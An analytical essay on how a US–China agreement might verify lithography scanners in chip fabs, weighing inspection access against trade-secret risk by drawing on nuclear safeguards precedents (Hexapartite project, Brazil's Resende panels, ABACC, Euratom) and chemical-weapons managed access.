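More visits would make hidden scanners easier to find, but each visit would take a rival's inspectors through a working fab. To check a declaration, inspectors need to know which scanners are there and whether the models and serial numbers match it, but a trained visitor could learn much more on the way to the machines.

| What a visitor could learn | Where it shows | Would an inspector need it? |
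|---|---|---|
| Which scanners the fab has | The machines and their nameplates | Yes |
| Whether the fab has upgraded a scanner | Parts inside the machine, service records | Only if the agreement limits capability |
| Mix and layout of other machines | Any walk through the clean room | No |
| Process steps and settings | Control screens and job lists | No |
| Output and yield | Movement of wafers, defect maps on screens | No |
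| Customers | Codes on masks and wafer carriers | Only if the agreement limits AI chips |
| Suppliers | Labels on machines, gas cylinders and chemical bottles | No |

Some of this is hard to hide. Fabs move wafers around in closed carriers that usually hold 25 each. Suppose a visitor to an invented fab with ten scanners sees five full carriers an hour arrive at one of them. If she also learns that each wafer makes 20 passes, and assumes the other scanners are equally busy, she can estimate the fab's output:

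10 × 5 × 25 ÷ 20 ≈ 62 finished wafers an hour, or about 45,000 a month.

The declaration would give her the number of scanners, so the fab would have to hide either the carriers or the number of passes.

Inspectors could learn secrets that belong to several companies. The fab's own secrets are mainly its process settings and yield. Its customers own the chip designs and may not want anyone to know how much they have ordered. The scanner's maker, usually ASML, owns the design of the machine. A fab that agreed to an inspection could therefore expose the secrets of companies that had not agreed to it.

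The risk to ASML depends on the type of scanner. Chinese engineers already run ASML's immersion DUV machines, so an inspector would learn little from the outside of another one. The risk is greater with EUV scanners, because no Chinese fab is known to have one. With its covers on, an EUV scanner looks like a row of large cabinets, but an inspector who arrived during a repair might see parts of the light source or the optics.

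### What thieves have taken

ASML has lost secrets several times. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen trade secrets about software that predicts how a mask's pattern will print and corrects the mask in advance. The court awarded ASML $845 million the following year. XTAL had links to a Chinese company, but ASML rejected press suggestions that the Chinese government was behind the theft.

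In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that he had gone to work for Huawei. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for sharing chipmaking files with someone in Russia.

Fab layouts are valuable too. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with taking floor plans and clean-room data to build a copy of a Samsung memory fab in Xi'an, China. He denied the charges.

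These cases all involve people who worked for the companies and had access to files. An inspector could not memorise a software program or a set of engineering drawings during an afternoon's visit, but she could remember roughly where the machines stood and which suppliers the fab used. The court cases are also a biased sample, because copying files leaves evidence, whereas an inspector who described what she had seen to colleagues at home would probably never be caught.

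A visit could also help a rival recruit engineers. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build China's EUV prototype, and an inspector who learned which engineers in a fab solved the hardest problems could pass on their names.

### Inspectors among the centrifuges

Countries with centrifuge technology faced a similar problem around 1980. Inspectors could measure the uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. But to check that nobody had rearranged the pipes, they had to enter the cascade hall, where the centrifuges stand.

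The IAEA's most urgent task is to detect highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month, and a significant quantity of less enriched uranium within a year (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*).

In November 1980, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. They wanted to agree on how far inspectors could go into the cascade halls of uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuges run.

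In an American contribution to the project, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered a plant that the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. They divided its process buildings into areas and asked what an inspector could check from each one and what secrets the inspector could learn there. An inspector could check the most from the floor of the cascade hall, but could also learn the most secrets there.

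They then went through 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and procedure, found 84 that might be useful, and reduced these to ten strategies. In the most intrusive, inspectors would carry radiation detectors among the centrifuges weekly or monthly. In the least intrusive, detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall would do most of the monitoring, although inspectors might still have to go in occasionally to confirm nothing important had changed.

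Gordon and colleagues also considered having a plant employee carry a camera around while the inspector gave directions from outside. They rejected this because the employee could misrepresent where the camera was or what it was filming. Fixed cameras were better because inspectors could verify their position and field of view. The same objection would apply to a fab that offered a video tour instead of a visit.

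Even allies found the negotiations difficult. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly ran an enrichment business, Urenco, but struggled to agree on a common position. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses government documents from the period to show that by late 1981 London and Bonn feared the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo. The participants never agreed on whether NPT safeguards should look for undeclared activity at all, but they did agree on what inspectors would do.

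The project ended in February 1983 with a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. It applies to commercial centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors work mostly outside the cascade hall, checking the uranium going in and out. They also make 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year to the hall, depending on the plant's capacity. The operator must admit them within two hours. Inside, they follow an agreed route, look for changes to the pipes and take agreed measurements.

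Two hours is enough to cover a sensitive part or put away documents, but probably not to put rearranged pipes back. The small number of visits also limits what inspectors can learn. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* notes that the project wanted the approach to apply equally to all holders of the technology. If only some plants had been open, their owners would have risked losing secrets to competitors whose plants stayed closed. The United States and Britain made the same commitment as the others, although the NPT did not require them to.

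Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that critics complain that, under the compromise, the IAEA does not measure how much each centrifuge can enrich. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the hidden capacity to make undeclared low-enriched uranium. Similarly, an inspector who counted scanners without testing them could miss an upgrade.

### The panels at Resende

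Brazil had not taken part in the Hexapartite project, and in 2004 it refused to give inspectors a full view of the navy-designed centrifuges at its new plant at Resende. Brazil said the design gave it a commercial advantage because magnetic bearings held up each rotor at both ends, rather than at only one end as in other designs.

The IAEA had already accepted panels hiding Brazil's centrifuges at the Aramar pilot plant. *Brazil's Enrichment To Go On* (Braun, 2005) quotes Odair Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, as saying that the IAEA changed its mind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. There was also a technical reason to be stricter at Resende, which is a bigger plant. It holds more uranium in its pipes, so more can go missing without looking suspicious.

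The IAEA asked for full visual access to the cascade hall, as it had elsewhere. Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would not be long enough to cover the parts it wanted to protect. In April 2004, Brazil stopped inspectors from seeing many of the components, which led to months of negotiation and unflattering comparisons with Iran.

Three inspectors returned on 19 October, under restrictions agreed the day before, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). This time Brazil showed them pipes and valves but left other components behind panels, as the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* describes. On 25 November the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's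 *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*.

The IAEA got less than it had asked for. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could keep hiding the bearings in the four groups of centrifuges planned for the plant's first module, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. Presumably the new casings would conceal the bearings, so inspectors could see the machines without learning how they worked. The agency also planned extra seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the centrifuges. Brazil and the IAEA were still negotiating the final procedures in June 2005.

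ABACC had reached its own agreement with Brazil in September 2003, before the dispute became public. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004), specialists reviewed this agreement in February 2004 and recommended more checks, which Brazil accepted. The talks with the IAEA then started from ABACC's approach. In November, ABACC and the IAEA tested a method that used photographs to compare the first group of centrifuges with its declared design, without letting inspectors see the machines.

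ABACC helped find a solution, but seems to have been satisfied with less access than the IAEA wanted. It may have understood the plant well enough not to need more. Argentina, which had enrichment secrets of its own, may also not have wanted to set a precedent for full access. The public record does not show which mattered more.

Some critics thought the panels hid a copied design. Palmer and Milhollin (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, doubted that Brazil was afraid of leaks, because the IAEA had long protected commercial secrets. They pointed to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Brazil arrested him in 1996. There was evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil. Squassoni and Fite mention rumours of a Pakistani design as well as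 a Urenco one.

This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Brazil's science minister insisted the technology was entirely Brazilian, and a country with an original design would also have had good reason to hide it. In Scoop's *Cablegate*, a leaked American cable from November 2004, a Brazilian diplomat describes the matter as routine and technical.

Palmer and Milhollin's other objection, which was more important for safeguards, was that Brazil might connect the centrifuges to a secret supply of uranium behind the panels. The plant would then appear less efficient to inspectors than it really was. Watching the points where gas went in and out would help only if there were no other connections.

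A covered scanner could raise the same suspicions. A Chinese fab might cover one to protect a new Chinese invention, or to hide copied ASML parts or an upgrade that broke the agreement. Inspectors could not tell which from the cover. The two countries would do better to agree in advance on what a fab may cover and what else it must show in return.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, and the host cannot simply refuse. But the host can use managed access, which lets it hide secrets as long as inspectors can still answer the question they were sent to answer.

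The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. If a building is especially sensitive, the host can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector enter. If the host does not give inspectors full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern in another way.

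Inspectors bring approved equipment, which the host may examine, and they can ask the host's staff to take photographs for them. Members can reject individual inspectors in advance. When the United States ratified the convention, it added its own condition that no sample collected on its territory may go to a foreign laboratory.

These rules give the host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, much longer than the Hexapartite rules allow. That is long enough to protect almost any secret, and perhaps to remove some chemicals.

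No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how managed access would work in a serious dispute. But the convention's inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, where companies also have secrets to protect. A protocol published by the UK government (2018) also requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

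### A visit to a fab

American and Chinese negotiators could combine these rules into a procedure for fabs. The following sketch is an inference from the nuclear and chemical precedents, and nobody appears to have tested anything like it in a working fab.

Before the first visit, the fab would list its scanners and prepare a floor plan. The plan could show where the scanners stood and omit the other machines. It could also stay at the fab, as IAEA safeguards already allow a state to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises if inspectors can consult it there.

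Inspectors could give the fab a day's notice instead of two hours, because the fab could not move a scanner overnight. Staff would then have time to cover screens, labels on masks, wafer carriers and chemical bottles, and to close any machine under repair. They could also stop moving wafers near the inspectors' route, though interrupting production would be expensive.

The inspectors would leave their phones and watches outside and put on the fab's clean-room suits. They would follow a fixed route past the scanners, compare each serial number with the list and read any tags. Their instruments would do only the agreed tasks and never connect to the fab's network. To reassure both sides, the inspectors could bring several identical tag readers, use one chosen at random and leave another for the host to take apart.

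If inspectors could only follow a fixed route, the host could hide a scanner elsewhere in the fab. They should also be able to choose a few other rooms at random, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An advanced scanner is so large that a look from the doorway might be enough to rule one out, even if covers hid the smaller machines. If something under a cover was big enough to be a scanner, the host would have to lift part of the cover or offer other proof. Inspectors could also measure the room to check for a false wall.

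Before the inspectors left, both sides would review the inspectors' notes. The report might contain only the serial numbers, the condition of the tags and any anomalies. If the host objected to a photograph, the two sides could seal it in a container and leave it at the fab until their governments resolved the matter. The host should not be able to remove an anomaly from the report simply by calling it confidential.

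This procedure would work reasonably well for counting scanners, but it would not reveal upgrades. To check for upgrades, inspectors would have to open the scanner, read its service records or have it print a test pattern. The test pattern would probably reveal the least about the scanner's design, but it would still show how well the scanner performed. The fab could also deliberately run the scanner badly to hide an upgrade.

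### Who should inspect?

ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from industry would be riskier in a chip plant. An experienced lithography engineer could spot an upgraded scanner much faster than a career diplomat, but she could also learn more from a partly covered machine and might return to work for a competitor soon afterward.

How much expertise inspectors need depends on the task. Someone with a few weeks' training could read tags and check serial numbers. A small group of specialists could go in only when an inspector found an anomaly they had to resolve. This would put fewer experts inside fabs, though the less experienced inspectors would probably miss some anomalies.

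The specialists could be retired engineers or academics, or they could agree not to work for chipmakers and toolmakers for several years afterwards. Long restrictions would make it harder to recruit good people, and engineers who had been away from industry for too long might not recognise the newest equipment. Each government could also reject inspectors it suspected of working for an intelligence service, but rejecting too many would leave nobody to carry out the inspections.

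### Is the risk acceptable?

Opponents could argue that no procedure can control what people remember. Even if one visit revealed little, twenty visits might show how a fab was expanding, which machines it was replacing and where it was having trouble. In chipmaking, knowing which approach a competitor has chosen can save years of experiments. Scientific exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories also set a discouraging precedent when they ended in the 1990s amid accusations of spying.

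American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Chinese inspectors might therefore need a licence or a special exemption to enter some parts of a fab.

Supporters could answer that secrets leak more easily in other ways, since fabs already admit engineers from many equipment suppliers and staff move between competitors. The history of centrifuge leaks supports this argument. A. Q. Khan, who took Urenco designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, worked for a Dutch subcontractor, and Schaab had worked for a German one. There seems to be no public case of an inspector stealing a centrifuge design, despite decades of visits to cascade halls.

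The risk from simply counting machines looks manageable, because inspectors need so little information that a fab could hide most of what a competitor would want. The risk would be much greater if inspectors had to open EUV machines, examine masks or find out which chips a fab was making. Some companies might then reasonably prefer no agreement.

Companies on the American side would worry most about rivals copying their technology. Chinese companies have manufacturing secrets too, particularly in making advanced chips with DUV scanners, but Beijing would probably worry more about what inspectors could report to Washington. Besides restricted parts, inspectors might find that a fab's yield was poor or that a Chinese-made scanner did not work well, and Washington could use this to decide where to tighten its export controls.

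An agreement could forbid both governments from using inspection findings for sanctions or military planning, and limit official reports to the list of scanners. Beijing still could not reliably find out what an American inspector had told officials in private. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese supplier a month after a visit, Beijing might blame the inspectors even if the information came from elsewhere.

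## Should the two states inspect each other or share an inspectorate?

An American inspector who worked for a joint agency would report to that agency rather than to Washington, which might slightly ease Beijing's worry about sanctions. Her employer matters more when she finds something wrong, because it determines who follows up and whether either government can suppress the evidence.

The INF and START treaties left verification to each government, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 1988 the United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency inside the Defense Department to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. ABACC borrows its inspectors from Brazil and Argentina, while Euratom has permanent staff who answer to the European Commission rather than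 to the member governments.

| | National agencies (INF, New START) | Binational agency (ABACC) | Permanent staff (Euratom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires inspectors? | Each government | ABACC's Commission, from each country's nominees | The European Commission |
| Who picks sites? | The inspecting government, within a quota | ABACC's Secretariat, in coordination with the IAEA | The European Commission |
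| Who holds the data? | Both governments | ABACC's Secretariat, which passes declarations to the IAEA | The European Commission |
| Who declares a breach? | Either government | Either government, after the Commission reports a discrepancy | The European Commission |
| Who can block a finding? | Nobody, but the accused can reject it | Probably either country's two Commission members | The EU's Court of Justice, on appeal |
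| Who can punish? | Either government, by leaving the treaty or taking its own measures | Either government, by suspending or ending the treaty | The European Commission, or the court if a government is at fault |

Governments keep the most control when they inspect each other directly, but then no third party can settle their disagreements. Euratom's members can take disputes to a common court.

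### Why Argentina and Brazil dropped their first plan

Under the first plan, the two countries' nuclear commissions would have inspected each other's plants. Each commission also ran or regulated much of its own country's nuclear industry, so each would have been inspecting its counterpart.

*“A verification cotton” between crystals* draws on a 2015 interview in which Marco Marzo said the negotiators dropped the plan for Brazil and Argentina to inspect each other because they feared that any anomaly would become a quarrel between governments. If a Brazilian official reported that uranium was missing at Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant, Brazil would in effect be accusing Argentina. Argentina would have to respond as a government, perhaps before anyone had checked the scales.

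A joint agency could ask the first questions instead. Because its staff came from both countries, Argentina would not have to treat a query as a Brazilian accusation. The operator would have time to find a wrongly copied weight before a minister had to defend it. If the uranium was missing, the two governments would still have to deal with each other, but their own specialists would already have examined the case together.

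Reciprocal inspections may have remained the formal plan for some months before the agency replaced them. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International lists them under the presidents' declaration of November 1990, and lists the agency only under the treaty of July 1991. Marzo, however, remembered the presidents announcing an agency at their 1990 meeting.

ABACC was also meant to be a buffer against the outside world, like the cotton wool in Campos's comparison, and it took on this role almost at once. According to Marzo, its first Secretary, Jorge Coll of Argentina, signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA one day after ABACC came into existence. NTI lists representing Argentina and Brazil before third parties among ABACC's tasks. In August 2025 the two countries sent a letter asking for ABACC to have observer status at the UN General Assembly (United Nations, *Observer status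 for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control*, 2025).

Neither Argentina nor Brazil wanted to go as far as Euratom. They kept their national commissions and did not open ABACC to other countries. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* describes the result as a middle ground between national inspections and a single regional organisation.

Marzo was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and he had spent much of his career at ABACC, so he had reason to think well of its design. His explanation is still convincing, because the problem he describes would arise between any two governments. The solution's effectiveness is harder to judge. ABACC's public record contains no serious breach, so the buffer has probably handled only small errors.

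### An empty bay in Oregon

Suppose a US–China agreement limits immersion scanners, and a fab in Oregon declares twelve. Inspectors find eleven and an empty bay. The manager says the company took the twelfth machine apart for spares in the spring and forgot to report it. She can show them some crates of parts, but says the company scrapped the frame and sent the lens to another of its fabs.

An empty bay does not violate a cap on scanners, since it means one fewer machine there, but the missing scanner may be running in an undeclared building.

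Most mismatches like this would probably be innocent. Suppose the two countries' register lists 600 machines, and one entry in a hundred goes wrong each year. That makes six innocent mismatches. If there is also a 10% chance each year that inspectors come across one real diversion, the share of mismatches that are real is about

0.1 ÷ (6 + 0.1) ≈ 1.6%.

These numbers are invented, but Euratom's experience at Dounreay and Lingen also suggests that inspectors will mostly find bad record-keeping. A good procedure has to resolve many small errors quietly without missing the rare serious case.

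If the inspectors work for the Chinese government, Beijing can have their report the same night, compare it with satellite images and other intelligence, and ask Washington for an explanation the next morning. US–Russian treaties provided private forums for such questions, including the Special Verification Commission under the INF Treaty and the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START. But neither body could rule on a dispute. If Washington repeated the manager's story and Beijing did not believe it, they would have no way to settle the disagreement, as happened between the United States and Russia over the Russian cruise missile.

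Direct inspection also makes it easy to overreact. A Chinese official who disliked the agreement could tell a newspaper that an American scanner had vanished, and American politicians might then defend the company before anyone had looked for the scanner. Beijing could also withhold an accusation until it became useful in a trade negotiation.

In a system modeled on ABACC, the inspectors would still be Chinese, but they would report to a joint secretariat. The secretariat would have to tell the governing commission at once, so the two governments would hear about the empty bay almost as soon as under direct inspection. But the secretariat itself would write to the company and send someone to the other fab to read the serial number on the lens. If the number matched, the secretariat would correct the register, and no minister would need to comment.

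The American half of the secretariat could also slow the inquiry, or warn the company which fab the inspectors would visit next. If the secretariat's two top officials swapped posts every year, as ABACC's do, an awkward case might wait until the other country's official was in charge.

A permanent staff could take the inquiry furthest without help from either government. It could order the company to produce the lens and decide whether to believe the manager. With powers like Euratom's, it could also penalise the company for failing to report the change. The process might not be quick. The European Commission took eleven weeks to decide on a sanction after the fuel company at Lingen reported its missing pallet.

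Enforcement would be the harder problem for a shared inspectorate. If an American company refused to cooperate, American officials would have to act against it on the instructions of a body that China helped to run, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on who led the staff, so they might deadlock over appointments instead of findings. And the agency would hold records of both countries' fabs in one place, which would make it a target for spies from either side.

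### Two votes against two

Now suppose the inspectors find a lens at the other fab, but with a different serial number. The joint secretariat sends the file to a four-member commission like ABACC's. The two Chinese members want to record a breach and the two American members call it a clerical error, so the commission does nothing.

A similar split helped end inspections in Korea after the 1953 armistice. The armistice set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members repeatedly split two against two over inspections in the North, and in 1956 the UN Command made the inspection teams leave the South.

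Automatic reporting would make such a split less damaging. For example, if a mismatch remained unexplained after ten days, the secretariat would have to send the same file to both governments. After thirty days, inspectors could visit any related site without a vote. Neither side could then hide the evidence, although this would not settle who was right. The deadlines would need some flexibility, or the secretariat might report a late form to ministers as quickly as a missing machine.

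A neutral chair with a casting vote could break a tie between the two sides. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981, shows that two hostile governments can accept a similar arrangement. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and the other three come from third countries. If the two sides cannot agree on the neutral members, an outside authority appoints them. But the tribunal mainly decides who owes money, and Iran set aside funds in advance to pay American claims. A government that lost a vote about a secret fab would have more at stake and could leave the agreement.

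The agency could also publish its technical findings without a verdict. Similarly, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization sends its member states seismic data and analysis, and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. In the Oregon case, inspectors might report that they had found eleven of twelve scanners and a lens with the wrong number. American and Chinese officers could both sign that report, even if they disagreed about what it meant.

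Publishing the findings would put pressure on the host to explain them, but it could also create the headlines that the buffer is supposed to prevent. Companies would also object to making details of their fabs public. Sending the findings only to the two governments would avoid most of these problems.

Automatic reporting of agreed facts looks like the most practical remedy, because each government would judge for itself whatever a commission decided. A deadlock over the verdict might therefore matter less than a deadlock over the next inspection. If the American members could stop inspectors from going to the other fab, nobody would see the lens, and there would be few agreed facts to report.

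### What the AI proposals choose

Scher and colleagues' proposal includes the full text of a treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs and track AI chips and the equipment that makes them, including lithography machines. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, set inspection standards and coordinate the work. The Council would appoint the technical body's director for four years and could remove them early. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

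This resembles ABACC on paper, but the inspections would be closer to the US–Soviet model. The governments would do much of the monitoring themselves, with help from their intelligence services. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing, so it would hardly act as a buffer between them. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis, and want each to give up as little autonomy as possible.

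Under this draft, if Beijing asked about the empty bay, Washington would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. Beijing could then request a challenge inspection of the other fab. Once the Council approved the inspection, Washington would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member state could search vehicles leaving the site. But approval requires consensus, so Washington could block the inspection, as well as a ruling that it had violated the agreement.

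Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council had only two members, nobody could vote, so every inspection would go ahead. A limit on the number of inspections would then have to prevent abuse, and the draft already sets one of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

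The draft also compares its Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members and can decide by majority, so no country can block a finding alone, whereas either member of a two-member council could.

If the Council is deadlocked, the draft still lets governments act alone. A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a Council member that had acted could veto criticism of itself. One missing scanner would not justify an attack under these rules. But if vetoes kept several suspicious cases open, the accusing state would have few options besides asking again or acting alone.

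Under the draft's rules, any transfer of chipmaking equipment within or between member states would need the approval of both Council members, based on the risk that the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. China could block a scanner bound for Arizona, a power it has never had, just as the United States could block one bound for Shanghai. This is more equal than today's export controls, but either government could use its veto to delay the other's fabs for unrelated reasons.

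Another provision in the draft might discourage stalling by requiring a plant that makes AI chips to stop if the technical body cannot monitor it, and to stay shut until monitoring is acceptable. A scanner agreement could similarly require a fab to switch off one or two machines until it had accounted for a missing one. The company would then want to find it quickly. The penalty would have to be small, since a rival could otherwise shut down a whole fab by querying one serial number.

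*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would work mainly through national regulators. Each government would supervise its own AI companies, and the agency would set common standards and check that the governments followed them. Trial inspections of data centres would come only in the last of five phases. If fabs were handled the same way, an American regulator would count the scanners in Oregon and the agency would check the regulator's work.

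That would expose fewer secrets, but Beijing would often have to trust an American count. The proposed penalty is to bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. This would matter a great deal to a country that depended on imports, but less to China as it made more of its own chips. The agency would also grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes that did not include China when the proposal was written.

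### Should governments delegate their security?

The strongest reason for direct inspection is that governments can use their intelligence without revealing it. If the CIA heard about an extra scanner in Hefei, American inspectors could go and look without telling anyone why. A joint secretariat might require American officials to explain their suspicion first to its Chinese staff, who could warn the fab or work out who the source was. A permanent international staff would create much the same problem.

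Direct inspection can also start quickly. American and Soviet inspectors began their visits on 1 July 1988, one month after the INF Treaty came into force, whereas ABACC needed three years to convince the IAEA that it was technically competent. The government that relies on the inspectors will suffer if they miss a secret fab, so it will want to choose them, train them and decide when their evidence justifies a response. American senators would probably be more willing to approve a treaty that left these decisions in Washington.

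A shared inspectorate is better at routine work than separate national teams. Its staff can correct minor errors without involving diplomats, and they get to know the same plants over many years. A count signed by officers from both countries is harder to dismiss than one from a rival's defence ministry. When relations deteriorate, the staff may keep discussing serial numbers after their governments have stopped discussing most other matters. This might not save the inspections, since either government could still refuse to let inspectors into its plants.

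The United States and China could combine the two approaches. Government inspectors would visit the fabs, while a small joint secretariat kept the register and made the first inquiries about any mismatch. The secretariat would receive each inspection report at the same time as the inspectors' own government, so neither side could hold one back for later use. Each government could analyze the reports itself and decide how to respond to a serious violation, while the secretariat handled most paperwork errors. However, this arrangement would provide less of a buffer than ABACC does, because an official in either capital could still leak a report as soon as it arrived.

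## Would allies and other states trust a two-power arrangement?

If American and Chinese officers both signed a count of scanners, neither government could easily dismiss it, but a third government might still wonder whether the two had agreed to overlook something. When Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate in the 1980s, observers in the United States and Western Europe feared that they might build a nuclear weapon together, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals*.

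The fear was reasonable, because Argentina and Brazil had both enriched uranium in secret and claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1985 Argentina proposed bilateral controls that would have been independent of the IAEA, although it wanted the agency to find them credible. Other countries would have had to rely only on assurances from two governments that had a motive to vouch for each other.

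Both governments needed outside approval for commercial reasons too. Argentina exported research reactors and had come under foreign pressure over its deals with Algeria and Albania. The United States was blocking sales of fast computers to Brazil, including some for the state oil company, because it feared they might help a weapons programme. Argentina and Brazil could not solve either problem just by reassuring each other.

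The Quadripartite Agreement of 1991 addressed the suspicion by adding the IAEA as an independent check. IAEA staff doubted ABACC's technical ability for about three years, but they did not have to rely on it during that time. By April 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, now credits ABACC with "a key role in regional stability" (World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*). It is hard to say how much of this confidence comes from the IAEA's involvement, because Argentina and Brazil also joined the NPT and consolidated civilian rule in the 1990s.

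### Why some doubt remains

Argentina and Brazil have not accepted the Additional Protocol, which would help the IAEA look for undeclared activity. States that accept it report more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice.

The IAEA's *Country Factsheets Argentina* and *Country Factsheets Brazil*, parts of which were updated in February and March 2026, list the Quadripartite Agreement but no Additional Protocol for either country. This is increasingly unusual. At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, while 47 had only the safeguards agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most of the 47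 have little or no nuclear industry, and only Argentina, Brazil and Iran among them appear to have built enrichment plants.

The protocol affects what the IAEA can conclude about a country. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) states that, at the end of 2022, the IAEA could conclude for 74 countries that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. For Argentina and Brazil, it concludes only that the material they declared has stayed in peaceful use.

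Brazil and Argentina have had different reasons to refuse Additional Protocols. Costa, in a dissertation on their nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, finds that Brazil came to emphasise technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted access to foreign markets. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil also ruled out further obligations until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament. Argentine opponents worried about ABACC's future. Grossi has praised ABACC as "a technical solution to a political challenge", but said in the same remarks that Additional Protocols would help inspection keep up with the countries' growing nuclear industries (IAEA).

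In June 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, revised its guidelines to accept a substitute for the Additional Protocol. The guidelines allow members to export enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", with safeguards that include a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's Board. The clause was clearly written for ABACC, though it does not name it.

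The clause is weak evidence that other states trusted ABACC, because Argentina and Brazil were already members of the group, which works by consensus, and could have blocked any rule that excluded them. It shows that the other members preferred accepting ABACC to having no new rule, and it still treats the protocol as the eventual goal.

The inspection standards outsiders expect also depend on who is asking, and governments that want a deal with a country seem willing to accept less than the full Additional Protocol. In November 2026 Grossi called the inspection terms of a planned US–Saudi nuclear agreement "very satisfactory", although they did not include an Additional Protocol. Inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, but only at nuclear facilities (Petronotícias' *Agência Atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita*).

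Even perfect inspections could not show other states what a future government will want. In August 2026 Renan Santos, a candidate for Brazil's presidency, said that the country would have to discuss acquiring nuclear weapons, though he thought it could not build them within ten years. He was the only candidate to propose this explicitly, according to Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026).

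### Soviet objections to Euratom

Euratom faced similar suspicion two decades before ABACC. In 1965 the United States proposed that the NPT rely on "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent" safeguards, which would have let Euratom's inspectors stand in for the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that Western European allies would then be inspecting themselves. It was particularly worried about West Germany.

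Euratom's members without nuclear weapons had their own objections to IAEA inspections. Euratom already inspected them, and they did not want a second set of inspectors. They also feared that inspectors from communist countries would learn their industrial secrets, while the nuclear-armed states escaped inspection. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT with the safeguards article left blank.

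In January 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union filled in Article III, the safeguards article they had left blank in their draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, but lets states negotiate that agreement together. The Soviet Union got IAEA inspection of West Germany, and Euratom's members could bargain as a group and keep their own inspectors.

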